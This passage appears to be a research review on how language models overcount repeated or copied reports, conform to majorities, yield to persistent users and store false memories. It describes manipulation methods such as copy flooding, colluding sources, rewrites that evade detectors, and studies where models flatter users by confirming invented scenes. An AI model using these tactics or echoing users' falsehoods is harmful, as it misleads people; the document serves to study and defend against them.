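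Some increase in acceptance was reasonable, because two reporters who had separately checked Tasken's birthplace could easily write the same short sentence. Identical wording is therefore weaker evidence of copying here than it would be in a full article. But with the note, which identifies the three reports as one wire story, a model should accept the claim about as often as it does after a single report. Acceptance rates were still 82 per cent for phi4 and 74 per cent for Llama, close to their rates without the note.

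Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. It accepted 64 per cent of the claims after one report but none after three copies with the note, although the copies still amounted to one report from the wire story. It also rejected every true claim that came with the note. When the researchers let it answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note, which is a much better response to a single unverified source.

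The effect of copies on Gemini 2.5 Pro was also clearer when the model could answer "Unsure". With that option, it called 11 per cent of the false claims true after one report, 59 per cent after three copies and 100 per cent after three reports in different words. In the true-or-false test, the rise from one report to three copies was not statistically significant.

The outlets' names also affected acceptance. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 per cent. A plain table listing each report's original source reduced acceptance more than the note did for Llama and Gemini Flash, to 42 and 49 per cent, but phi4 still accepted 88 per cent. A false note saying that the copies were independent did not significantly raise any model's rate, perhaps because the models already treated them as independent.

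Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after five copies than after three, and fewer still after ten. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93 per cent when the three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but without them its acceptance rate for ten copies would still be only 61 per cent. The models may have treated so much identical text as a sign of unreliability. Consistent with this, phi4 accepted only 55 per cent when the three copies appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, rivals that would not normally print the same sentence. The drop gives little protection, because someone spreading a falsehood could stop at three copies.

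Models were more resistant when a false claim contradicted a fact they probably knew from training. phi4 accepted 7 per cent of such claims without any report and 24 per cent after three copies. Its acceptance of true updates to known facts rose by a similar amount, from 5 to 20 per cent. The copies therefore made phi4 more likely to accept both corrections and falsehoods, but no better at telling them apart.

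### Removing copies before the model judges

Since a note did not help every model, Metales and colleagues tried changing the model's input. They simulated 30 days of reports reaching a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which kept learning from the claims a judge approved. Each false claim had one original report and ten exact copies. In one version, the judge received all the reports so far. In the other, a program grouped the copies it detected and gave the judge only the earliest report from each group.

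Showing one report per group cut the share of false claims accepted from 57 to 33 per cent with phi4 as the judge, from 56 to 35 with Llama, from 63 to 47 with Gemini Pro and from 75 to 65 with Gemini Flash. Acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Gemini Flash improved least because it usually accepted the first report, and removing copies always leaves one report.

Simple counting worked badly. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports let in every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims, many of which had a single source. Requiring two separate groups still let in 57 per cent of the falsehoods. The simulation assumed that the program recognised each copy with a probability of 0.92, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was

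$$1-0.92^{10}\approx0.57$$

Each missed copy looked like a second source. If a model counts missed copies as independent confirmation, a person who sends more copies is more likely to get it to accept a falsehood, even though each copy is easy to detect.

Whether the small model learned a claim depended mainly on whether the judge let it in. When the model trained once on each claim, it learned 83 per cent of the falsehoods about invented people. When it trained on every copy, it learned 86 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

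### Rewrites and colluding sources

The detector relied on shared wording, so it missed rewritten copies. Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, and the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals.

The researchers therefore added a test based on names, dates, figures and quotations. A rewrite usually keeps these details, while an independent report tends to add others, such as a new witness. The test flags a later article as a copy if more than 60 per cent of its details also appear in the earlier one. It caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites, and 74 per cent when phi4 was told to add invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

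The test did poorly on articles that journalists had rewritten themselves. It detected 11 (17 per cent) of the 63 pairs in which both articles drew on the same source, such as a press release or an agency story. A journalist who reworks a press release usually adds names and figures, which the test counts as signs of independent reporting. The test therefore detects machine rewrites fairly well but dependence in general poorly.

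The researchers next ran both detectors on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. The table shows the percentage of claims each judge accepted when it saw all the reports and when it saw only one from each group.

| Claims | phi4, all → one per group | Llama 3.2, all → one per group |
|---|---|---|
| False, exact or near copies | 57 → 9 | 56 → 7 |
| False, machine rewrites | 67 → 14 | 62 → 9 |
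| False, rewrites with invented details | 67 → 34 | 62 → 25 |
| False, two colluding sources | 62 → 61 | 30 → 30 |
| True | 51 → 49 | 34 → 24 |

The first row overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those chains of copies. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. Llama's loss of 10 points on true claims is a real drawback. It had accepted many of those claims only because they were repeated, and removing the copies took away that reason.

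Colluding sources agree on a falsehood but write their own reports, so there is no copied text to find. A rule that required support from two separate groups accepted 99 per cent of these false claims. Bara proved that text alone cannot always reveal whether reports share an origin, so better text comparison can't fully solve this. Evidence from outside the articles might help, such as who owns the outlets and when each one published.

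These results come from claims that the researchers planted, and the judge read only the sentence containing each claim. A natural stream of news would also contain hedged claims, partial corrections and articles that make several claims.

### Repetition against credible sources and distinct documents

In the experiments described so far, no report contradicted the repeated claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how models handle contradictory reports. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about the same fictional person, place or product and asked which was right. The tables differed in one detail. When neither version was repeated, the models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts.

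The researchers then set one government table against two social media reports, arranged in three ways. When two accounts each supplied an identical table, all 13 models switched to the social media version, and its probability rose by an average of 34 percentage points. When a single account supplied the same table twice, the probability rose by 30 points. When one table carried both accounts' names, it rose by 6 points, and the models still favored the government table.

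The last arrangement had as many sources as the first but less than a fifth of the effect. The models were therefore responding mostly to text that appeared twice, and hardly at all to the number of accounts behind it. This makes them vulnerable to copies, and they may also undervalue a real majority that a summary mentions only once.

Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. The researchers had more success training Gemma-3-4B to keep its original answer when a table appeared a second time. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79 per cent in one comparison while keeping 73 per cent of the model's preference for government sources. The training didn't include cases where a second report was new evidence, so the model could have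 succeeded by discounting every second report.

Search results rarely repeat each other word for word. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents. For 200 of the questions, each model received up to ten documents opposing its initial answer, which were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

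| Model | Different documents (%) | Paraphrases of one document (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

With only one or two documents, different documents persuaded Llama-3.1-70B more often than paraphrases did, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. When the model had first seen one document on each side, paraphrases had less influence, and Llama again responded more to different documents. Paraphrases still persuaded some of the smaller models more.

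Naphade concludes that the models combine evidence using crude cues such as frequency. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of independence. An automatic rater judged three quarters of the documents in the collection to be weak evidence, and one of the extracts offered as evidence is an entry from a bibliography. Ten different documents may therefore include several that hardly address the question, whereas ten paraphrases of a clear argument all address it. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may also have made the argument clearer than it was on the original page.

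The three differently worded reports that persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro every time contained the same claim and no further evidence, so they resembled Naphade's paraphrases more than his separate documents. Both experiments suggest that rewording can make repetition more persuasive. The results on source names conflict, however. The number of sources made a large difference to Llama 3.2 in the study by Metales and colleagues, which compared copies from one outlet with copies from three, but little difference in the study by Schuster and colleagues, which compared one account with two. The tasks may explain this, since a model that must choose between two versions can't reject both.

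### The illusory truth effect

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested whether text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, shows the illusory truth effect, in which repeated statements seem truer to people. They had 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants each rate 32 statements on qualities such as how interesting they were, then rate a second set that included some of the same statements.

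On a six-point scale, earlier exposure raised the truth rating of a statement at the midpoint by 0.26 for people and 0.54 for the model. It did not raise ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness for either. This pattern matches an illusory truth effect rather than a general liking for whatever is familiar.

Later models respond to repetition in different ways. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, asked four small models to act as social media users and read five short news feeds, with one post appearing in every feed. The models then rated that post and three new ones on a seven-point scale, producing about 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the repeated posts scored.

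| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, as in the 2023 result. Qwen rated repeated posts higher on everything, especially importance, so familiarity seems to have raised its ratings in general. Llama's truth ratings rose only slightly, and GPT-5-nano's did not change significantly.

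Some models therefore show an illusory truth effect, but a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another. The surrounding posts also affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for 25 per cent of the variation, about as much as differences between the statements.

These ratings are weaker evidence about belief than the true-or-false judgments above. The models were told to play a social media user, so a higher rating may reflect how they expect such a person to react. The experiment also compared posts that had appeared five times with posts that had never appeared, so it can't show whether the later appearances had any effect beyond that of the first.

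### Recognising a shared source and using it

A model might overcount copies because it can't detect that they share a source, or because it doesn't use that fact when judging the claim. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models for both problems using 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagreed.

In one test, two observers gave conflicting reports. One had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record, and asked which report it supported in a separate request. They then swapped the two records and measured how much each model's choices changed.

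A Bayesian with no prior view of the observers would estimate their reliability at (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.8 and (4 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.5. When the observers disagree, these estimates give odds of four to one in favour of the better one. A model that always picked the likelier answer would change its answer in every scenario after the swap, an effect of 100 percentage points.

Another test started with a single report and changed one thing at a time. First the same report appeared twice, then a second speaker passed it on, and finally the second speaker had made a separate observation. Only the last change adds an evidence root. The table shows the effects for five models in percentage points.

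| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Swapping records | Repeating a report | Adding a speaker | Adding a separate root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

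All five models could identify the observer with the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol used this information every time, and Qwen3.5-27B almost never used it. The models would have scored nearly the same on a test that only measured whether they could identify the reliable source.

The results on copies are more encouraging. In all eleven models for which the study reports this test, a separate observation had a larger effect than either a repeated report or an extra speaker. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, moving 4 points in response to both kinds of copying together and 75 in response to the separate observation. Claude Opus 4.7 gave copies much more credit, moving 27 points in response to them and another 27 when the separate observation was added.

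A model that does well in this test may not count roots elsewhere. In another set of scenarios, which also varied the observers' track records and the quality of their evidence, separate roots changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point. The model followed the track records almost exclusively. The text also always stated who had observed what, which ordinary web pages rarely do.

Changing how facts are presented can make a model use information it already has. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before the question, the effect of swapping the sources' track records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 to 26 points. When they organized the facts by source and added a rule for weighing them, the effect reached 64 points. The same treatment had almost no effect on how Qwen3.5-9B used track records, though it made that model more responsive to whether claims had separate origins.

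*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit et al., 2026) found a similar gap with real medical papers. One clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and a later subgroup analysis. The later paper may add useful detail, but it draws on the same trial.

One of their cases concerns erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine. The researchers first gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then asked whether a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of another trial, ARISE, came from an independent study. The model chose the ARISE report in all ten attempts. In separate requests, the researchers gave it the later STRIVE analysis and asked it to assess the combined evidence. It marked that analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

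The same thing happened with asthma and kidney disease, the other two subjects in the original test of shared trials. GPT-5.5 correctly treated exact repeats as adding nothing, so it wasn't merely counting documents. But it seems to have treated any paper with a new title and new results as a new study.

In two later cases, telling the models to group papers by trial cut GPT-5.5's errors from four in five attempts to none, and GPT-5.5 still credited the independent trial every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B continued to make the error in every attempt.

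The sample is small, because only five of the fourteen medical subjects isolate the question of shared trials, and repeated attempts on one subject don't add new cases. The researchers also had to discard many of the smaller models' answers for breaking the required format. The study is good evidence that GPT-5.5 can make this mistake consistently, but it can't show how common the mistake is across medicine.

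### Training a model to follow provenance

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to use information about where reports came from. Each artificial training text described a yes-or-no question, the past accuracy of several sources, and a set of reports. It also stated whether each report contained a new observation or passed on an earlier one, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly with Bayes' rule.

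The method compares versions of the same case. Let *z* be the model's log odds for "yes" and *t* the correct log odds. The subscript 0 stands for the original report alone, *R* for the same text with relayed copies added, *N* for the text with a new observation added, and *RN* for the text with both. Training rewards the model for satisfying

$$z_R=z_0,\qquad z_{RN}-z_R=t_N-t_0$$

The first equation means copies should leave the model's answer unchanged. The second means a new observation should have its full effect, however many copies came before it. Without the second equation, a model could do well by never updating. The training also penalised the model for changing its answer when the same reports appeared in a different order.

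After eight relays of one report, the comparison models, which had trained only on the correct probabilities for individual texts, moved by about 1.0 to 1.1 in log odds, enough to change the odds by a factor of roughly three. With the new method, the movement was about 0.1, and errors in responding to new evidence fell by 41 to 44 per cent.

The most useful control changed only whether a report was a copy or a new observation, keeping its author and stated result the same. On a scale where 1 means the model fully reproduced the correct difference between the two, the comparison models scored 0.03 and 0.07, while the newly trained models scored 0.78 and 0.77. The newly trained models had therefore learned to treat copies and new evidence differently, rather than resisting both.

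The comparison models, however, were trained on the original text and six versions that each added a new observation, but not on versions with relayed copies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing copies during training rather than from the equations. A fairer comparison would have trained these models on the copied versions too, with the correct probability for each.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop in which people passed on a model's answers more often when the model was more confident. After three rounds, the new training method had reduced the various errors by 65 to 91 per cent. Copies could do the most harm in this kind of loop, because a model's own statement returns to it looking like agreement from others. But the simulation labelled every returning report as a relay. A user who repeats what a chatbot said last week will seldom say where the idea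 came from, so a system would need another way to trace it before this training could help.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in many languages. It does little original reporting, so its millions of articles come from far fewer sources. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding the web to influence AI models, a practice that researchers at the American Sunlight Project had called "LLM grooming".

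Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. They audited four chatbots and found that 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to sites linked to the Kremlin. They blamed data voids, subjects that few reliable sources have covered, where a search may return a Pravda page because there is little else to find.

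The two rates are not comparable because NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated people who wanted help spreading them. Its figure measures how chatbots perform under a deliberate test, not how often ordinary users encounter these claims. The two explanations are compatible, because search results are easiest to flood where there is little reliable coverage.

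Neither audit shows whether the number of copies affected the chatbots' answers. A researcher could test this by repeating the same question while varying the number of Pravda pages the chatbot receives. If one page has as much effect as ten, the lack of reliable coverage is the main problem, and removing copies would achieve little because one page would remain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 93 per cent of false claims after a single report, would probably behave this way. If ten pages have more effect than one, as three copies did for phi4, removing the copies should help.

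## Majorities and long conversations

Even if copies were removed, the number of people stating a claim could still influence a model. People sometimes give an answer they can see is wrong because everyone else in the room has given it, and models do something similar when a prompt lists other participants' answers. A single user who keeps insisting can also change a model's answer over several turns.

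### Asch's experiment

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch put one real participant in a room with seven to nine confederates who followed his instructions. Everyone looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines matched its length. The right answer was obvious. On some trials the confederates, who spoke first, all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them about 32 per cent of the time, according to Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. When one confederate gave the right answer instead, the rate fell to about 5.5 per cent.

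Conformity also depends on who makes up the majority. In a 1990 conformity experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, participants conformed 58 per cent of the time when the majority belonged to their own group and 8 per cent when it belonged to another.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. One is normative influence, the desire to fit in. The other is informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence about the question, and only this can justify a change of belief.

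### Seven wrong peers

Soffer and colleagues adapted the experiment for 12 open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion weights. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The questions came from nine tasks, including exam science, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's lines. The researchers scored only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. The models switched to the majority's answer 13.3 per cent of the time on average. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, did so 40.8 per cent of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent.

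The researchers then added a sentence assigning the model to a group, and they also labelled each participant with a group. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

| Groups named in the prompt | Majority from the model's own group (%) | Majority from the other group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green, with no meaning given | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4 | 11.8 |
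| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The rates for human majorities (11.8 per cent) and the model's own family (16.4 per cent) do not differ significantly from the 13.3 per cent without labels. The most important result is the 4.2 per cent in the first row. The Group Green label cut conformity by about two thirds, even though belonging to the group is unrelated to whether a participant is right. The models therefore made fewer mistakes because of an irrelevant label, and they would probably also have discounted a Green majority that was right. The experiment can't confirm this because its majorities were always wrong.

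A lone dissenter greatly reduced conformity among Asch's participants, but did not reliably do so among the models. When one of the seven gave the right answer and belonged to the same group as the other six, conformity hardly changed. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other one, conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. The increase was smallest when the groups were AI assistants and humans. Even so, a person who correctly objects to what several AI agents have agreed could make another agent slightly more likely to side with those agents.

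Claimed credentials had a larger effect than group membership. The models followed the wrong majority 19.6 per cent of the time when the prompt labelled it "safety-aligned", and 6.2 per cent of the time when the prompt labelled it as not safety-aligned. The prompt gave no evidence for either label.

Reasoning before answering reduced models' conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the effects of group labels. But it may also make models less willing to accept a majority that is right, as it did in another 2026 study cited by Soffer and colleagues.

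These rates don't show whether the models conformed too much. Suppose the seven participants work separately, each picks the right one of four options 60 per cent of the time, and their errors fall evenly on the other three. Each answer then multiplies the odds of the chosen option against the model's own by 0.6/0.133, or 4.5, and seven matching answers multiply them by about 37,000. A model that began a thousand to one in favour of its own answer should switch. But if the participants' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated reports treats the seven answers as 1.75 independent ones, which multiply the odds by only about 14, and the model should keep its answer.

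The prompts did not say which of these cases applied. Soffer and colleagues count every switch as an error because they wrote the wrong answers themselves, but the models could not have known that. The effect of the Blue and Green labels is better evidence of a fault, because no assumption about independence could justify it.

### Five peers and ten

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) varied the size of the majority and how far its answer was from the model's own. The study tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences with a missing word. In one sentence, about a rainforest destroyed despite protests, GPT-6 Luna most often filled the gap with "relentless".

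Each model completed each sentence 100 times, which showed how often it chose each word. It then chose between four words, again 100 times, first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the same word. That word was always one the model had chosen less often than another option when alone.

With ten participants, the share of trials in which the models chose the majority's word rose by an average of 49 percentage points when it was not their favourite but was one they often wrote themselves. The average rise for these words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models had never written the word, the share rose by 30 points if its meaning was close to that of their favourite and by 24 if it was somewhat different, but did not rise if it was very different.

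The size of the majority mattered only up to a point. A single participant produced a rise of 22 points for words the models already used. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten changed the average by less than 3 points for every type of question that showed any effect, and GPT-6 Sol followed ten participants less often than five.

A levelling off like this could be sensible. If the participants' errors have a correlation of 0.2, five participants count as 2.8 independent reports and ten as only 3.6. But this may not be why the effect levelled off. The average would also level off if five participants were enough to convince a model completely on some questions while no number would change its answer on others.

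Either way, doubling a crowd that already agrees seems to gain little. Someone spreading a falsehood would do better to choose one the model already finds plausible. Kawada and Kellis found the same for a single assertion. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could lead a model away from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

The same pattern could be a problem for true news. A model whose information is out of date may find the correct answer very implausible, and ten people who give that answer might have no more effect than one. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this because it was about word choice. Several words can fit a gap equally well, so a model that follows the majority's preference has not accepted a falsehood. The words that had no effect may also have been poor choices.

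Neither experiment put several people in one chat with a model. The "human participants" in Soffer and colleagues' study were lines of text the researchers wrote, and they appeared only once. Coworkers in a real shared chat can give reasons or withdraw a claim, and some may agree only because a manager spoke first. These results can't show how a model would weigh what such a group says.

### Redundant support in groups of agents

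AI agents that share a message board can sustain a false belief by repeating it to one another. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied this in a simulated task where agents had to schedule meetings. Some agents acted as adversaries and falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. Chidichimo then examined which messages kept the other agents believing this.

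To find out, Chidichimo measured how a model's answer changed when messages were removed. Let *M* be all the messages and *h*(*M*) the log odds that the model gives the false answer after reading them. For any message *i*, two quantities describe its role:

$$\delta_i=h(M)-h(M\setminus\{i\}),\qquad s_i=h(\{i\})-h(\varnothing)$$

The necessity of message *i* is how much the log odds fall when it alone is removed. Its sufficiency is how much they rise when it is the only message present. Support is redundant when any one of several messages would be enough to produce the answer, so none of them is necessary. For example, if three agents have each written that a colleague is travelling, deleting one message leaves two others containing the same claim.

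The main test used 220 cases in which an agent had already accepted the false claim. The table shows how often the agents gave the false answer when asked again.

| Messages removed | False answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| The single most necessary message | 50 |
| A random set, as large as the group Chidichimo's method selected | 41 |
| The group that Chidichimo's method selected | 2 |

Removing the selected group of messages raised correct answers from 18 to 80 per cent. The group averaged 8.2 messages, about half the conversation, and Chidichimo classified the support as redundant in 188 of the 220 cases. Ranking messages by their individual scores and deleting the same number left only 4 per cent false answers, so an elaborate search was unnecessary. The test included only agents that had already been deceived, so the 58 per cent does not measure how often agents are deceived by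 such claims.

An agent can show redundant support even when it reasons well. Chidichimo's measure does not register increases in the odds of an answer beyond 16 to 1. If one honest witness is enough to reach that limit, removing any one of three independent witnesses makes no measurable difference, just as with three copies. An agent that gave copies no extra weight would also show redundant support, because any one copy would leave it with the same belief.

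The result matters more for anyone trying to correct a falsehood. A person who deletes one false message and sees the agent repeat the claim might conclude that the message had no influence, when the other messages were enough to produce the same answer without it. Deleting whole groups of messages is risky unless someone already knows which claim is false, because it removes the support for any answer, true or false. In recorded rounds of the game Among Us, where players try to identify impostors, this method reduced correct votes against an impostor from 92 to 54 per cent.

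Adding agents that have not seen the falsehood is a gentler remedy, but it often fails. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports on group debates in which some agents had received false information. When a misinformed agent began with a wrong answer, it finished with the right one in only 10 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the group. For Llama-3.3, the rate rose from 15 per cent with two unaffected peers to 36 per cent with four. GPT-OSS and GLM-4.7 showed no clear benefit from a larger unaffected majority. The unaffected peers could be wrong for other reasons, so the experiment does not measure how agents respond to a majority that is always right.

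### Ten rounds of argument

A long conversation can change a model's answers even without a majority. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after giving them something to discuss or read. They measured both the models' stated views and their actions. For example, a model that says it supports veganism might later have to choose a restaurant, and its choice also implies a view on veganism.

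In the debates, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer a potentially unsafe request. In the other tests, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing or searched for material themselves, and answered questions about issues such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's position changed.

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: actions | Reading: stated | Reading: actions | Research: stated | Research: actions |
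|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

GPT-5's stated position changed in more than half of the debates. It moved an average of 29 points from its starting point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Some of this may be ordinary variation, since a model can answer the same hard dilemma differently each time. GPT-5's stated views on the political questions seem fairly steady, because only 1.7 per cent of them changed after it had done its own research.

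A model's stated views did not reliably predict its actions. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions much more often than its stated views, while GPT-5 did the reverse. When another model tried to persuade them over two to ten rounds, the models' stated views shifted early and then settled, but their actions kept changing. Someone who only asked a model for its opinion after a few rounds would miss much of the later change in its actions.

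These results are not directly comparable with a model switching its answer from Canberra to Sydney. Moral and political questions often have no settled answer to check a model against, and a good argument can be a reason to change one's mind about them. No likelihood ratio determines how far ten rounds of debate should move a view on a moral dilemma, so a large shift is not necessarily belief drift.

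Two further results suggest that the quality of the arguments was not the main cause. GPT-5 changed its stated position 72.7 per cent of the time when its opponent relied on facts, and 64.4 per cent when the opponent cited the support of high-status people. In another test, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences in conservative books that were closest in meaning to the questions. Grok 4's views shifted in 90 per cent of cases with the full text, and still did so with the 200 closest sentences missing. They conclude that the overall tone of the material matters more than specific information. But a program chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, and a long book can make the same argument elsewhere.

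### Insistence on a false fact

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) spent three turns trying to mislead models on exam-style questions with right answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 27 per cent, and the first turn had the largest effect.

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tried gentler pressure. They chatted with 12 models about 1,000 popular films and then asked each model about "the scene with the Hitler reference", whether or not the film had one. If the model didn't confirm the scene, they said they meant the scene with an explicit reference to Hitler. They estimate that about 11.6 per cent of the films do mention him.

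| Model | Confirmed after the first prompt (%) | Confirmed after either prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 34.1 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5 | 77.3 |
| Average of all 12 models | 40.9 | 53.3 |

Most of the models accepted far more scenes than could exist. Dutta and colleagues see the rise after the second prompt as a sign that persistent users can get a model to echo them. But the second column counts a film if the model agreed after either prompt, so it could only stay the same or rise. If GPT-5 had the same 46 per cent chance of agreeing each time, it would have reached 71 per cent, slightly more than it did. The second prompt could also only add films where the model had already resisted once, so the figures can't show whether insistence made it more or less likely to agree.

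Claude Opus 4's low rate is mostly a strength, but it was below the share of films that really mention Hitler, so the model must have failed to confirm some true references. A model that denied every reference would look even better in the table but would be wrong about roughly one film in nine.

The researchers also had five models write true and false statements about films. When the models checked their own statements in a separate request, they judged about 92 to 99 per cent correctly. A user then described two of the scenes a model had invented as favourites. DeepSeek went along with 64.6 per cent of these and Gemini with 58.7 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent for GPT, 11.2 per cent for Grok and very few for Claude. DeepSeek and Gemini often praised the user's taste and explained why the scene was so moving.

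Most of the invented scenes that a model accepted were ones it had recognised as false when checking them. This looks more like going along with a user than a lasting change of belief, but the researchers did not ask the models afterwards whether the scenes were real. One of them writes in Stuff that it is unclear why some systems resist better than others, or how they would respond to pressure outside self-contained subjects such as films and novels.

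A University of Arizona team tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in conversations that contained repeated false statements. Kelley reports in *Study*, the university's account of the research, that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, and four corrected every error when given a second chance.

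Some of the models alternated between accepting and rejecting a false statement during the conversation. If a test scored only the final answer, the result could depend on when the conversation stopped. The researchers ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most persuadable, but mainly because it tended to answer sarcastically and they couldn't reliably tell what it meant. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the model would have treated the claim.

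The length of a conversation may itself affect a model's answers. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) reports weaknesses on yes-or-no questions that varied with conversation length and appeared only in tests with several turns. To separate the effect of length from that of repetition, a researcher could compare a user who repeats a falsehood ten times with one who states it once and spends nine turns on something else. If both conversations changed the answer equally, the repetition would have had no additional effect.

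A model's own replies may partly explain the effect of a long conversation. Once GPT-5 has described an imaginary scene in detail, that description becomes part of its context. An early concession could therefore make later ones more likely even if the user adds no evidence, which would fit Tan and colleagues' finding about the first turn. Starting a new conversation removes the concession from the context, unless the product has saved it in memory.

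## False claims stored in memory

A new conversation normally removes what users said in the last one, but an assistant with memory saves some of it and brings it back. Suppose an employee tells a company's assistant, while asking about something else, "I think Alice got promoted, so she's probably an administrator now." Software, usually with a language model's help, first extracts statements that seem worth keeping. It then stores them in a database outside the model, sometimes merging them with earlier entries. When someone later asks a related question, the software retrieves the few entries closest to it in wording or meaning. Finally it places them in the context, often as a list of memories above the question. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write the process as

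$$M=\mathrm{Extract}(D),\qquad R=\mathrm{Retrieve}(q,M),\qquad y=G(q,R)$$

where *D* is the past conversations, *M* the store, *q* the new question, *R* the entries retrieved for it and *y* the model's answer. The past conversations affect the answer only through *R*, so nothing that extraction drops can come back later.

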